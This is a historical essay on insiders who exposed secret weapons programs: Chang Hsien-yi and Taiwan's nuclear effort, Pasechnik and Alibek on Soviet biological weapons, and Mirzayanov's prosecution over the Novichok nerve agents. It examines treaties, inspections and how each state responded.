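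Augustyn described the resettlement process in The Cipher Brief's *The Dangerous Business of Exfiltrating Spies*. A case officer may promise resettlement to recruit someone, but the agency grants it only to people who have contributed significantly to American security. It decides case by case whether other relatives, such as a mother-in-law living with the family, can come too. After questioning the defector, it usually provides a new identity, a house, an income and, if needed, English lessons for the family. It stays responsible for defectors for life and, unlike the federal witness protection program, does not expel those who break the rules.

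Defectors still lose a great deal. Most spouses did not know about the spying, the children may have to cut off their friends, and the defector's old profession seldom transfers. Chang was lucky to keep working in his field, at a US government nuclear laboratory in Idaho, until he retired in 2013. Defectors who go home take a serious risk. Russian agents persuaded Alexander Zaporozhsky, a former Soviet intelligence officer, to visit Moscow in 2001, and a court there sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

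An insider has no right to any of this. Officials grant it at their discretion, based on the person's usefulness to the United States, so the law offers little to someone who takes evidence to a newspaper or international inspectors.

### Closing the program

President Chiang Ching-kuo, Chiang Kai-shek's son, died on 13 January 1988, four days after Chang flew out. His successor, Lee Teng-hui, was a civilian reformer. The Reagan administration had feared that General Hau would use the change of leader to seize power and order the scientists to build weapons. Albright and Stricker say this fear was why Washington decided in 1987 to end the program.

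American officials confronted Taiwan with what they knew. They wanted Taiwan to permanently disable the unfinished plutonium plant, close the research reactor, and give up the reactor's heavy water and spent fuel. Heavy water lets a reactor of this type run on natural uranium, and the spent fuel contained plutonium, so removing both would make it much harder to restart the program.

The BBC reported that Taiwan agreed to end the program within a month of Chang's escape. Workers filled the plutonium plant with concrete, using 50 trucks and most of the island's concrete output for the day. The story became public in March, when the Los Angeles Times relayed a New York Times report that Taiwan had stopped building the plant and had shut the reactor. Taiwan still denied that it had planned to make nuclear weapons. The National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* (2014), a list of declassified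 papers, includes State Department documents from that March on decommissioning the reactor and documents from May and June on shipping the heavy water to the United States. By late 1988 American officials no longer had significant concerns, according to Farley, though removing most of the spent fuel took a few years.

Estimates of how close Taiwan had come to a bomb differ. The BBC reported that it was one or two years from completing one. Hau's figure of three to six months was the level of readiness he had ordered, which INER could not have reached without a working plutonium plant.

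### Evidence and leverage

The United States had been pressing Taiwan over its nuclear program for a decade before Chang defected. Burr (2007), in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, found that Taiwan resisted this pressure and kept American officials uncertain about its program, even though it depended on American support. In a secret 1977 agreement, Taiwan accepted limits on its nuclear work and temporarily stopped its weapons research. American officials reviewed its research plans item by item. In one telegram, the State Department asked Taiwan not to analyse irradiated fuel chemically until the two governments had agreed how to distinguish such analysis from plutonium extraction.

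Chang played no part in any of this. Albright and Stricker say that, contrary to what many people had assumed, he was not an American spy in the 1970s, so Washington probably had at least one other source at the time.

The concessions came slowly, however. The State Department's *Chronology of TRR Conversion/Spent Fuel Return Program* shows that in 1977 the two sides agreed to study removing the reactor's spent fuel and converting the reactor to low-enriched uranium. In October 1980 INER disparaged the American plan and proposed a partial conversion instead. Taiwan first agreed in writing in June 1982. Negroponte (1986) reviewed the matter for the State Department in *Taiwan Research Reactor TRR Spent Fuel*. The reactor was still running and discharging 180 fuel rods a year, and about 2,000 rods, or about eleven years' worth, were in storage. He nevertheless called the safeguards adequate.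 Officials were still working on a draft agreement for the next phase of fuel removal on 7 January 1988, the day before Chang's family left for Japan.

Taiwan gave up the reactor and the plutonium plant within weeks after Washington confronted it with the evidence. Albright told Cheung that Chang was the most crucial informant and had given the United States evidence "that Taiwan couldn't deny". Chang described his role more modestly, telling the BBC that the Americans already "had all the evidence" and needed him only to corroborate it. Both accounts could be true if much of that evidence had come from Chang during the previous four years. Taiwan would also have found it much harder to dismiss a senior official's inside account than a satellite photograph.

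But Chang's evidence would have had little effect if Taiwan had been able to ignore it. Taiwan relied on the United States for enriched uranium for its power stations, imports that its armed forces and industries needed, and help against China. It could have lost all three by refusing to give in. Vanunu's evidence was also detailed, yet no government used it to press Israel. American leverage probably explains why Taiwan gave in, and Chang's information helps explain why it did so quickly and completely.

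Chang had been a regular informant since 1984, but for most of that time the Americans continued their slow talks about fuel rods. They acted when they began to fear who would succeed Taiwan's president.

This account relies heavily on Chang and on Albright and Stricker, who call him a patriot and want Taiwan to honour him. Ordeman (2023), in *Review Essay*, gave their book two stars out of five and wrote that it left "a great deal to be desired".

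### Traitor or patriot?

Taiwan's military listed Chang as a fugitive in 1988. The Taipei Times (2017) reported that the authorities pursued him for twelve and a half years, until the warrant expired in July 2000. There is no public record of an attempt to abduct or kill him. Seizing a man under CIA protection in the United States would have been reckless for a government that relied heavily on Washington.

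He and his family still faced some pressure. According to Taiwanese press accounts, his parents were harassed in Taiwan, and a Taiwanese military agent found the family's American home through a child's school and tipped off a journalist. The family moved overnight. Chang has never gone back to Taiwan, and he told the BBC that his only regret was not seeing his parents before they died.

Chang stayed silent for decades, then told his story to the historian Chen Yi-shen for a book of interviews, *Nuclear! Spy? CIA*, published in Taipei in December 2016. He said he only wanted people to learn from what had happened, not to make money or correct a miscarriage of justice.

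The book revived the argument about him. Wang Ting-yu, a legislator from the ruling Democratic Progressive Party, told the BBC that betraying one's country "cannot be forgiven", although his party opposes nuclear weapons. Alexander Huang, a professor of strategic studies, told Cheung that Chang was a traitor because the weapons would have given Taiwan something to bargain with. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2017) compared Chang with Justin Lin, an army officer who defected to China, and suggested that both men had conflicted feelings about the regime they served.

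Other critics are angry at Washington. A 2019 opinion article in the Taipei Times complained that the United States had used its power over Taiwan to strip the island of strategic capabilities while helping China become a superpower. Farley thinks American concern about the spread of nuclear weapons was genuine, but also notes that closing the program kept Taiwan dependent on the United States for its security.

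It is unclear whether Taiwan would be safer with the bomb. Huang's bargaining argument works only if Taiwan could have finished a weapon before China found out and acted on its threat to attack. Albright thinks the program would have made an attack more likely and might have led Washington to cut military aid. Su Tzu-yun, of a defence research institute in Taipei, argues that precision missiles can now destroy a Chinese landing force, which is what the planners wanted nuclear weapons for.

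A stronger complaint is that Chang decided the matter for everyone else. He told a foreign intelligence service, and the Taiwanese public learned of the program only after the Americans had acted. But the generals and scientists who ran the program had not consulted the public either, and Taiwan, which was under martial law until 1987, had no independent parliament or court he could turn to.

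## Vladimir Pasechnik, Ken Alibek and Soviet biological weapons

From 1975 until at least 1992, the Soviet Union and then Russia ran the largest biological weapons program in history, in breach of a treaty that Soviet diplomats had helped to write. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the program's institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Ken Alibek, then called Kanatjan Alibekov, was a deputy director of the network that included the institute. He left for the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account. Neither man went to prison. Moscow kept denying the program for more than two years after Pasechnik defected, and foreign inspectors have never seen the military laboratories at its centre.

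### A treaty without inspectors

Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. Britain's draft had also banned research and provided for inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, as Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, his testimony to the US Congress. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, but the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its program at the end of 1971, a few months before its diplomats signed the treaty.

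Part of the push for Soviet biological weapons came from scientists who wanted funding. Soviet biology lagged far behind the West's, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could produce better weapons. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) repeats a possibly apocryphal remark attributed to Ovchinnikov that the Central Committee would give nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

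Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, which the government set up in 1973 or 1974 and presented as a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines. The military budget paid for it, and a general ran it. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities in the whole program and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover, some of them outside Biopreparat.

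Estimates of the workforce differ, partly because some cover only Biopreparat and others cover more of the program. Pasechnik described several thousand scientists and technicians at Biopreparat, according to an obituary by Wright (2001), *Vladimir Pasechnik*. Estimates of Biopreparat's total staff run from 30,000 to about 50,000. The Federation of American Scientists gives 25,000 to 32,000 for the military and civilian laboratories together. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed many former staff for their 2012 history and put the whole program at 65,000 scientists, engineers and support workers, according to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Their estimate is probably the best for the whole program.

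The authorities told very few of these people what the work was for. In slides for a talk on the book, published by the University of Maryland (2013), Leitenberg described layers of cover that the program's managers called "legends". The open legend was that an institute did civilian work, which was true of about 15 per cent of its work. Staff with more access were told that the institute was developing defences against germ weapons. Only people with a special "F" clearance learned officially that the weapons were for attack. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance.

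Many people without F clearance must also have guessed the program's purpose. Igor Domaradsky, a senior Biopreparat scientist, thought that only a complete innocent could have failed to understand it. The number of people who could have exposed the program therefore lies between the few with F clearance and the whole workforce, so any estimate of how often insiders speak out has a wide margin of error.

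Some insiders also knew about the weapons without knowing they were illegal. *Pravda* reported that the convention had come into force but did not print the articles containing the main obligations. Biopreparat scientists later said nobody had told them about the treaty. Military scientists knew about it, but their superiors told them that the Americans were breaking it. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told Biopreparat's staff the same thing but never produced evidence.

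American agencies had spread a similar story. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After 1969 they used a double agent to suggest that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons program. They stopped in mid-1971, after the National Security Council and the CIA found out. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the campaign had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. According to the summary of his book in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, however, the campaign may have reinforced an existing suspicion.

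### Why Western governments were unsure

In 1979 anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological plant. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, and the Soviet foreign ministry accused them of harming the Biological Weapons Convention and destroying détente.

Christopher Davis worked on the problem of Soviet biological weapons for Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff from 1987. He recalled in Frontline's interview *Dr. Christopher Davis* that academics had poured "a lot of cold water" on earlier suspicions. The American government had also accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal toxins, or "yellow rain", for use in Southeast Asia, but Leitenberg's research found that the Soviet program never produced such toxins. Because the Americans had abandoned their biological weapons, many people assumed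 that such weapons did not work. Davis called this completely untrue and said that the American program had been at its peak when it closed.

By the late 1980s Davis and his colleagues were convinced that the Soviet program existed. They knew "quite a lot of the bones", as he put it, but had little detail about the weapons, and satellite photographs could not supply it.

### What Pasechnik told the British

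Pasechnik ran the Institute of Ultrapure Preparations, one of Biopreparat's main research centres. The online encyclopedia article *Vladimir Pasechnik* quotes him as telling the British that he could not sleep at night because he kept thinking about the work. It says he began planning to defect in 1988 but had no permission to travel abroad until 1989. During a trip to France in late October of that year, he asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris, and within hours he was on his way to England.

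The specialists who questioned Pasechnik over the following months included Davis and David Kelly, the head of microbiology at the British defence laboratory at Porton Down. Pasechnik described a large, expensive and secret network across the Soviet Union that had operated continuously since the early 1970s. Its scientists were trying to make germs deadlier and more resistant to antibiotics.

Davis said that his heart sank when he read the first message about Pasechnik, because the information pointed to a strategic program, meaning one that could change the outcome of a whole war. Analysts had been debating the question, and some thought that any Soviet biological weapons would be for the battlefield. Davis inferred a strategic purpose from the work on plague and smallpox, which spread from person to person. An attacker could infect a fairly small number of people in a city and let them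 infect the rest, but an army has little use for such a weapon near its own troops.

Later research supports most of this but not all the related claims. Leitenberg found that the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them by 1990, and that its reserve factories could have made thousands of tons within a year of an order. But the existing stockpile still consisted of older strains that had not been genetically modified. He found no evidence of a germ warhead for an intercontinental missile, although Davis discussed such a weapon as real. The bombers and cluster bombs that Leitenberg found could not have reached the continental United States outside Alaska, so their likely targets were in Europe and China.

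Pasechnik's account carried weight because he had directed an institute and could describe particular buildings, projects and people. It also fitted what intelligence agencies already had. Kelly (2002), in *The Trilateral Agreement*, wrote that by the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had an impressive collection of intelligence on the program. But only Pasechnik's account was credible enough to attract the attention of senior policymakers. Satellite images and other intelligence helped officials judge whether he was telling the truth, and without them his evidence would have been much easier to dismiss.

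### Denials to the West and lies at home

The Soviet response to the defection is unusually well documented because Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms control for the Communist Party's Central Committee, kept notes and copies of secret papers. Hoffman (2010) published a set of them in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*.

Moscow had begun preparing for questions about its biological weapons before Pasechnik left. In November 1986 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, discussed a plan to destroy the stockpile but keep the research and the factories, because it expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring inspectors onto Soviet soil. The managers still believed in the program. In July 1989 Biopreparat's head, Yuri Kalinin, recommended germ weapons to a Politburo commission as a bargain. Katayev's notes, which Hoffman showed in a talk at Lawrence Livermore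 National Laboratory (2011), record unit costs of $2,000 for conventional weapons, $800 for nuclear, $60 for chemical and $1 for biological.

After Pasechnik's defection, Soviet officials argued about how much to admit. On 5 January 1990 the foreign ministry sent fifteen people a draft proposal to exchange some information with the Americans and tell the West that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was under investigation. Five days later the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that there had been no accident at the military site and that an exchange would contradict everything Moscow had said. Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the proposal the next day. Two Central Committee staff members, one of them Katayev, complained that Karpov had had no right to disclose such information, though he had sent it only to other Soviet officials.

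On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a memo about the program. Hoffman calls the memo a very selective account and thinks it shows that Soviet officials lied to their own president as well as to the world. Gorbachev nevertheless knew enough to recognise his later denials as false. In June he told the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, that there were apparently facilities in the field, but not quite of the kind she meant. In late July officials met twice to draft an answer for the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, to give his American counterpart, James Baker. On 1 August Shevardnadze told Baker that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons.

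Alibek took part in this deception. Biopreparat and the arms industry had prepared a written reply to the May protest, and Alibek brought it to Karpov. According to Leitenberg's University of Maryland slides, Karpov said he knew who Alibek was and what he did, and added, "I know that none of what is written here is true." In his memoir, Alibek called the reply a lie from beginning to end.

British and American leaders, ministers and ambassadors raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, always in private. They did not want to weaken Gorbachev, who was dealing with German reunification, food shortages and republics that wanted independence. Their restraint was understandable, but it gave him little reason to confront his generals, and it kept Pasechnik's information from Soviet citizens and most of his former colleagues. Unlike Vanunu, who had made his evidence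 public, Pasechnik left it to the two governments to decide who would hear his.

American officials repeatedly gave Soviet leaders versions of a CIA summary of what Pasechnik had said, and gave another memorandum to the Russian foreign minister at the end of 1991. The army and the KGB controlled what information reached civilian ministers, so some of them probably learned more about the program from a defector than from their own generals.

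### The visits of January 1991

Under this pressure Gorbachev invited the British and Americans to visit Biopreparat. Officials then spent months negotiating the length of the visits, the size of the team, vaccinations and the definition of each site. Kelly, who took part in the visits, wrote that the delay gave the Soviet side time to clean up and prepare a cover story for each institute.

In January 1991 the team visited four institutes, including Pasechnik's own in Leningrad, which it had chosen because he knew them well and could supply recent details. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, officials claimed that quarantine rules closed the plague laboratories. Davis entered a dark steel chamber there, and his hosts said the bulb was missing. When a colleague passed him a small torch, a Soviet official seized his hand and held it for several minutes. The inner door had deep dents, which suggested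 that explosives had gone off inside to spread germs over test animals. The hosts said that the door had not fitted and that workmen had used a hammer on it.

At Vector, technical staff admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them. At the Leningrad institute, the hosts said that the explosive test chambers were for agricultural projects and that the enclosed milling machines ground salt.

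Without an insider's briefing, the visitors might have found some of these answers plausible, and they would not have known which rooms to insist on seeing. Even so, Kelly conceded that the visits produced no "smoking gun". Pasechnik's evidence was enough to convince people who had access to it, but a government with fourteen months to prepare could still keep proof out of the visitors' view.

### Alibek's departure and Yeltsin's admission

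The Soviet side had asked for visits in return. In December 1991, the month the Soviet Union dissolved, a delegation toured four American sites. It saw decaying storage bunkers, old fermenters and abandoned weapons-filling lines, and claimed that the United States was keeping a program in reserve. Alibek was in the delegation, so he could compare what he saw with what the KGB had been telling his staff.

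Alibek resigned in 1992 and fled to the United States with his family. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, he wrote that he had spent seventeen years in Biopreparat and had given American officials their first comprehensive picture of its work. He had a better overview of the program than Pasechnik, who had directed a single institute. He had also been on the Soviet side during the 1991 visits and could confirm that the hosts had deceived the inspectors. He was a particularly useful second witness because he knew both the program and the methods the state had used to discredit Pasechnik.

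Alibek's public account of Soviet missiles is less reliable than his account of the organisation he helped to run. Leitenberg notes that a biological warhead for the SS-18 intercontinental missile did not come up in Alibek's debriefings, and that American intelligence agencies do not believe one existed. Work on such a warhead started in the 1970s, earlier than Alibek claimed, and was never completed.

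Russia had admitted the program before Alibek arrived. In early 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, privately told British officials that the program had continued under Gorbachev and said he would try to close it. The Americans pressed him to say so publicly. He did, and on 11 April he issued a decree ending the program. But the officials who had run it had advised him to keep it. He promised to dismiss several of them, including Kalinin, but never did.

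### The Trilateral Agreement

In August 1992 Britain and the United States protested again, because another defector from Pasechnik's old institute had told them that forbidden work was continuing there. Russia agreed to talks in Moscow. On 14 September the three governments issued a joint statement, usually called the Trilateral Agreement, in which Russia acknowledged past violations and promised to let the other two visit any non-military biological site at any time. Visits to military sites were to follow once the three governments had agreed on procedures.

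The first test was a Russian inquiry into the Leningrad institute that November. The British and American observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The investigators then concluded that nothing improper was going on.

Four visits to Russian sites followed in 1993 and 1994. At three of them, the teams found signs of weapons work since 1975, such as production halls hardened against attack and space for weapons-filling lines. But two of these sites shared their grounds with other organisations that the visitors also wanted to inspect. The Russians defined a site by its legal boundaries and would open the neighbouring buildings only if the visitors gave up another visit.

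Russia also insisted on equal treatment. Its inspectors visited two American plants belonging to the drug company Pfizer, which let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to have compromised any commercial secrets, but they alarmed the whole American drug industry. The industry's hostility contributed to the American decision seven years later, in 2001, to reject a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the convention.

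The military laboratories stayed closed to visitors. Russian negotiators demanded agreement on definitions and "rules of the road" before any visits, and asked for access to American military laboratories overseas. In April 1994 Britain and the United States gave confidential accounts of their old weapons programs. Russia offered nothing in return until October, when it gave a presentation that fell well short of what the two governments had expected. The process ended in April 1996 with a letter from the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, which the Americans never answered. Leitenberg blames the Russian negotiators for the collapse. Kelly also criticised Russia's refusal to cooperate, but he thought that all three governments had lost the will to continue.

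Kelly judged that the visits confirmed Pasechnik's account of every site they covered. The visits also led to the dismantling of some equipment at Obolensk, and two large plants changed their use, though Kelly was unsure how much of this was due to the agreement. Russia's economic collapse had left the institutes short of money, and some turned to civilian work to survive.

The United States had nothing like the leverage over Russia, a nuclear power, that it had over Taiwan, and it was trying to keep Yeltsin in office. Leitenberg and Zilinskas called Russian compliance "ambiguous and unsatisfactory". Zilinskas wrote that high-level Russian officials have since again claimed that the Soviet program was purely defensive.

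### How the two men escaped punishment

Pasechnik and Alibek were both out of their government's reach before it knew what they had done. Pasechnik's escape depended on getting permission for a single foreign trip in 1989. His superiors had refused him permission before, and if they had done so again, he would have had to contact a foreign government from inside Leningrad while watched by the two KGB departments that each institute contained. Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, spied for the Americans while still in his post, and they used him to pass on some of their disinformation. The Soviet Union executed him in 1988.

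Britain flew Pasechnik out of France within hours, kept him in a safe house and withheld his name. The Spectator (January 1993) said that no British newspaper or magazine had yet named him. Moscow already knew who had defected, so the silence mainly kept journalists away and let the governments negotiate in private. It may also have suited the Soviet authorities, who could hardly try Pasechnik in absentia for exposing a program they denied having.

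The timing also helped. The Berlin Wall fell about two weeks after Pasechnik defected, and by the time Alibek left, the Soviet Union, whose secrets he had sworn to keep, had broken up. Russia wanted Western aid and had just admitted the violation. A Biopreparat deputy director who tried to resign and emigrate ten years earlier would almost certainly have failed. There is no public evidence that Moscow tried to abduct or kill either man. Their safety is weak evidence of how a stable police state would act, or even of how Russia treated other insiders at the time, since it jailed Vil Mirzayanov after he exposed its chemical weapons work in 1992 without leaving Moscow.

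Both men made sacrifices to leave. Alibek, a decorated colonel who expected to become a major general, gave up his career and his country. His wife and children had to start again with him, but they were beyond the reach of the Russian authorities. The fate of Pasechnik's relatives in the Soviet Union is much less well documented.

Pasechnik died in Wiltshire on 21 November 2001, aged 64. Some people have called his death suspicious, mainly because it came a few weeks after the anthrax letters in the United States. Saxon (2001), in *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected*, reported that he died of a stroke, citing Davis. Some people doubt Davis because he was a former intelligence officer, but he was also a doctor who had known Pasechnik for years. No public evidence points to murder. Russia would also have gained little from killing him, since he had told the British what he knew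 twelve years earlier.

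## Vil Mirzayanov and the Novichok nerve agents

In September 1992, two Russian chemists, Vil Mirzayanov and Lev Fyodorov, reported in a Moscow weekly that a military laboratory had developed an exceptionally powerful nerve agent while their government was promising to give up chemical weapons. Security officers arrested Mirzayanov a month later, and a closed court tried him under unpublished secrecy rules. Prosecutors dropped the case in March 1994. He had spent about 40 days in prison, compared with Vanunu's 18 years. But his disclosure had little effect on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments added the agents, known as Novichok, to the treaty's lists only in 2020, two years after an attacker used one in the English city of Salisbury.

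### A weapon planned around a treaty

Nerve agents disable an enzyme that switches off signals from nerves to muscles, and a victim can stop breathing within minutes. Novichok, Russian for "newcomer", is a family of such agents. *A History of the Soviet and Russian Chemical Weapons Program* (Leitenberg, 2019) traces it to May 1971, when the Soviet leadership approved Foliant, a secret effort to find agents that were deadlier, more stable and easier to produce than existing ones. The program's chemists made hundreds of variants, and the armed forces accepted one for use. Mirzayanov said that some variants were five to ten times as toxic as older agents such as sarin. Journalists have often repeated such figures, but *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) found that no verifiable public data on the agents' toxicity existed as of 2018.

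In March 1983 a second secret decree ordered binary versions, which keep two fairly harmless ingredients apart until the shell or bomb is in flight. The United States was developing binary weapons too, after years of open debate in Congress. According to Leitenberg, Soviet planners also wanted binary weapons because the ingredients could resemble ordinary industrial chemicals, which would let the program evade inspections under a future treaty.

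That treaty was the Chemical Weapons Convention, which diplomats finished drafting in September 1992. Governments signed it in January 1993, and it came into force in April 1997. It bans every toxic chemical that anyone makes or keeps as a weapon, whether or not the treaty names it. But routine declarations and inspections depend on three lists, called schedules, of known agents and their ingredients. Inspectors would have no routine reason to look for an unlisted agent, even though a state that had one would be breaking the treaty, and their laboratories might lack the reference data to recognise it.

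It is less clear whether Russia was already breaking an agreement in 1992. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of chemical weapons in war, so the 1971 decision was legal, unlike the later expansion of the germ weapons program. Mikhail Gorbachev announced in 1987 that the Soviet Union would stop making chemical weapons. Agreements with Washington in 1989 and 1990 provided for data exchanges and an end to production, but neither side ratified them and they took effect only in part. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian Whistle-Blower Calls Closed Trial ‘a Crime’* (1994) pointed out that Russia had made no specific promise to stop developing such weapons. Waller's *Post-Soviet Sakharovs*, written in late 1993 to rally American support for the chemists, argued that the 1989 agreement required Moscow to list the agents it was developing, and that it had listed none. Mirzayanov exposed broken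 assurances and probably a plan to cheat on the coming treaty, which gave him a better claim than Vanunu's but a weaker one than Pasechnik's.

### A department for hiding traces

Mirzayanov had spent 30 years in Soviet weapons work. His employer, the State Research Institute of Organic Chemistry and Technology (GosNIIOKhT), had about 3,500 staff in Moscow and branches in the provinces. He rose to head its department for countering foreign intelligence, where he sampled the surroundings of its facilities to make sure that spies could not detect traces of what the institute made.

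The samples showed him that the institute was contaminating its neighbourhood with deadly substances, which he found at 80 times the maximum safe concentration. Waller cites another scientist who said that staff routinely released discarded gases above Moscow through faulty filters. According to *A book review* (2010) of Mirzayanov's autobiography, he said he spoke out mainly because of the danger to the environment and public health. He gave the writer David Wise a broader reason: "It occurred to me that I was engaged in a criminal enterprise."

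Mirzayanov published his first article in the newspaper *Kuranty* in the autumn of 1991, a few months after Gorbachev secretly awarded the Lenin Prize to the institute's director and two generals for the new agents. Hardly anyone noticed the article. The journalist Yevgenia Albats later wrote that the KGB left him alone because of the political turmoil, which followed the failed coup of August 1991.

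Negotiators settled the treaty's lists of chemicals by the end of 1991, so *Kuranty*'s readers learned of the program at about the last moment when adding a new agent would have been easy. But the diplomats would have needed to know what to add, and Mirzayanov had not published a formula.

His second article, "Poisoned Politics", written with the chemist and environmental campaigner Fyodorov, appeared in *Moscow News* less than two weeks after negotiators agreed on the Convention in Geneva. For safety, they also spoke to Will Englund, the *Baltimore Sun*'s Moscow correspondent. They reported that the institute had produced a binary weapon stronger than any known before, and Mirzayanov said that field tests had continued into 1992, after President Boris Yeltsin had promised to respect the earlier pledges. Clarke wrote in *Secret trial of Russian scientist* (1994) that the article neither named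 the substance nor gave its formula, and that Western experts reportedly took little interest.

Leitenberg says that nobody wanted to reopen the negotiations, which had lasted six or seven years, and that the possibility never came up. The decision is easy to defend, since changing one list would have invited every government to reopen its own complaints. But it meant that the treaty did not specifically mention the weapon that Soviet planners had designed to evade it.

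### Zheleznyakov, Uglev and Petrenko

Other insiders soon supported Mirzayanov's account. Andrei Zheleznyakov, a chemist who had tested the agents, went public in late 1992. According to Waller, the institute's managers pressed staff to ignore safety rules to finish testing one of the agents, Novichok-5, in time to compete for the 1987 Lenin Prize. A leak in a test chamber poisoned Zheleznyakov. Colleagues took him to hospital, where the KGB told the doctors that he had eaten a bad sausage and had them sign a promise of secrecy.

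Zheleznyakov refused to accept the blame for the accident. The institute let him retire and draw a disability pension as long as he kept quiet. He had cirrhosis, hepatitis and epilepsy, and he waited five years before speaking. He died on 13 July 1993. No public evidence suggests that anyone harmed him for talking, but the condition on his pension was a less visible form of control, because he could lose the money he lived on if he spoke.

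Vladimir Uglev helped create the agents at the institute's branch near Shikhany, a closed town on the Volga. He described fifteen years of this work in the magazine *Novoe Vremya* in early 1993, after Russia signed the Convention. He lost his job, and the Security Ministry, which had taken over the KGB's internal work, opened a criminal investigation even though he had immunity from prosecution as an elected local councillor.

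Uglev worried that corrupt officers would sell the formulas to other countries or to terrorists. He wanted Russia to announce the new agents officially and put them under international control before that happened.

Vladimir Petrenko, a councillor in the nearby town of Volsk, had volunteered to test a protective suit as a young army officer in 1982, and he believed that the army had exposed him to a new poison. His immunity protected him when he first spoke to constituents. After he defended Mirzayanov and Uglev at a Moscow conference in February 1993, managers at the Shikhany laboratory assembled its scientists and asked them to support lifting his immunity. The managers reported a unanimous vote against him, while his supporters said that 800 of the 1,100 voters had backed him. The army reportedly made the seemingly contradictory accusations that he was a fabricator and that he had revealed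 secrets.

### Secret lists of secrets

Security officers arrested Mirzayanov on 22 October 1992 and took him to Lefortovo, the KGB's old prison in Moscow. Reform-minded members of parliament helped get him released on 3 November, but he remained under restrictions during the investigation. Officers also searched the offices of newspapers that had published the chemists' claims. In April 1993 they questioned Englund for three hours.

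Prosecutors charged Mirzayanov with disclosing state secrets, an offence under Article 75 of the criminal code that carried up to eight years in prison. They did not accuse him of working for a foreign power. To convict him, they had to show that the information was a state secret, and the defence's best arguments were against that claim.

The Russian government's definition of a state secret was secret. Amnesty International, in a 1993 paper on Russian legal reform, described this as an inheritance from the Soviet Union, where unpublished directives routinely overrode the constitution and published laws. The only way a scientist could check the rule before publishing was to ask the officials who wanted him to keep quiet.

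The government also seems to have added chemical weapons to its list of secrets only after Mirzayanov's alleged offence. Wise's article, which Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan had printed in the Congressional Record under the heading *Russia's Secret Nerve Gas* (1994), reported that they were not on the list when officers arrested Mirzayanov. Wise supposed that the government had left them off to avoid advertising that it had them. Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed an order adding them on 30 March 1993, six months after Mirzayanov's article. Mirzayanov obtained the order, which was marked "Top Secret", while preparing his defence. His lawyer argued that the state could not punish someone under a rule it had written after the fact.

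Russians then adopted a new constitution in a referendum on 12 December 1993. It forbids courts to apply laws affecting people's rights unless the state has published them. Mirzayanov wrote his article before the constitution existed, but it was in force when his judges sat in January 1994, and the defence said it bound them.

Mirzayanov also argued that he had revealed no real secret, because he had no access to technical information on making the weapon and had disclosed none. Albats wrote that the article gave no test locations and that every formula and name in it had already appeared in the Soviet press. But three scientists who prepared expert opinions for the prosecution confirmed that the institute had made Novichok and related agents, and concluded that Mirzayanov had therefore betrayed a secret by describing the work.

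The German judges in the Weltbühne case had reasoned similarly when they held that an article was dangerous because it was true. The argument is coherent, since a weapon's existence can be a secret even if its recipe stays hidden. But to make it, Russia had to confirm in court what it was concealing abroad. The Center of Ecological Policy of Russia remarked in a 1994 study that Mirzayanov's talk of binary weapons had been only a hypothesis until the authorities proved it by prosecuting him. It also cited a rule in Russia's secrecy law against classifying ecological information. That rule might have protected his account of contamination, but it would have been hard to apply to a weapons program.

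The three judges rejected all his motions on 24 January 1994. According to Mirzayanov, the prosecutor, Leonid Pankratov, told them that Yeltsin had said Russia had the same secrets as the Soviet Union. Mirzayanov refused to take further part in a closed trial, and officers arrested him again on 27 January. Clarke reported that the prison held him in a 15-square-metre cell with about 50 other men, then in a smaller group where seven prisoners shared four mattresses. As public attention grew, the authorities moved him to a cell with one other man.

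### Why the prosecutors gave up

The prison released Mirzayanov on 22 February. On 11 March the acting prosecutor general, Alexei Ilyushenko, closed the case "due to the absence of corpus delicti", meaning that Mirzayanov's actions were not a crime. The Iofe Foundation's *Mirzayanov Vil Sultanovich* records the decision and the dates of his detention.

Officially, Mirzayanov won on legal grounds. But most of the legal defects in the case had existed for a year or more, and the judges had just dismissed them. The defects allowed Ilyushenko to end the case, but they do not explain why he did so that March.

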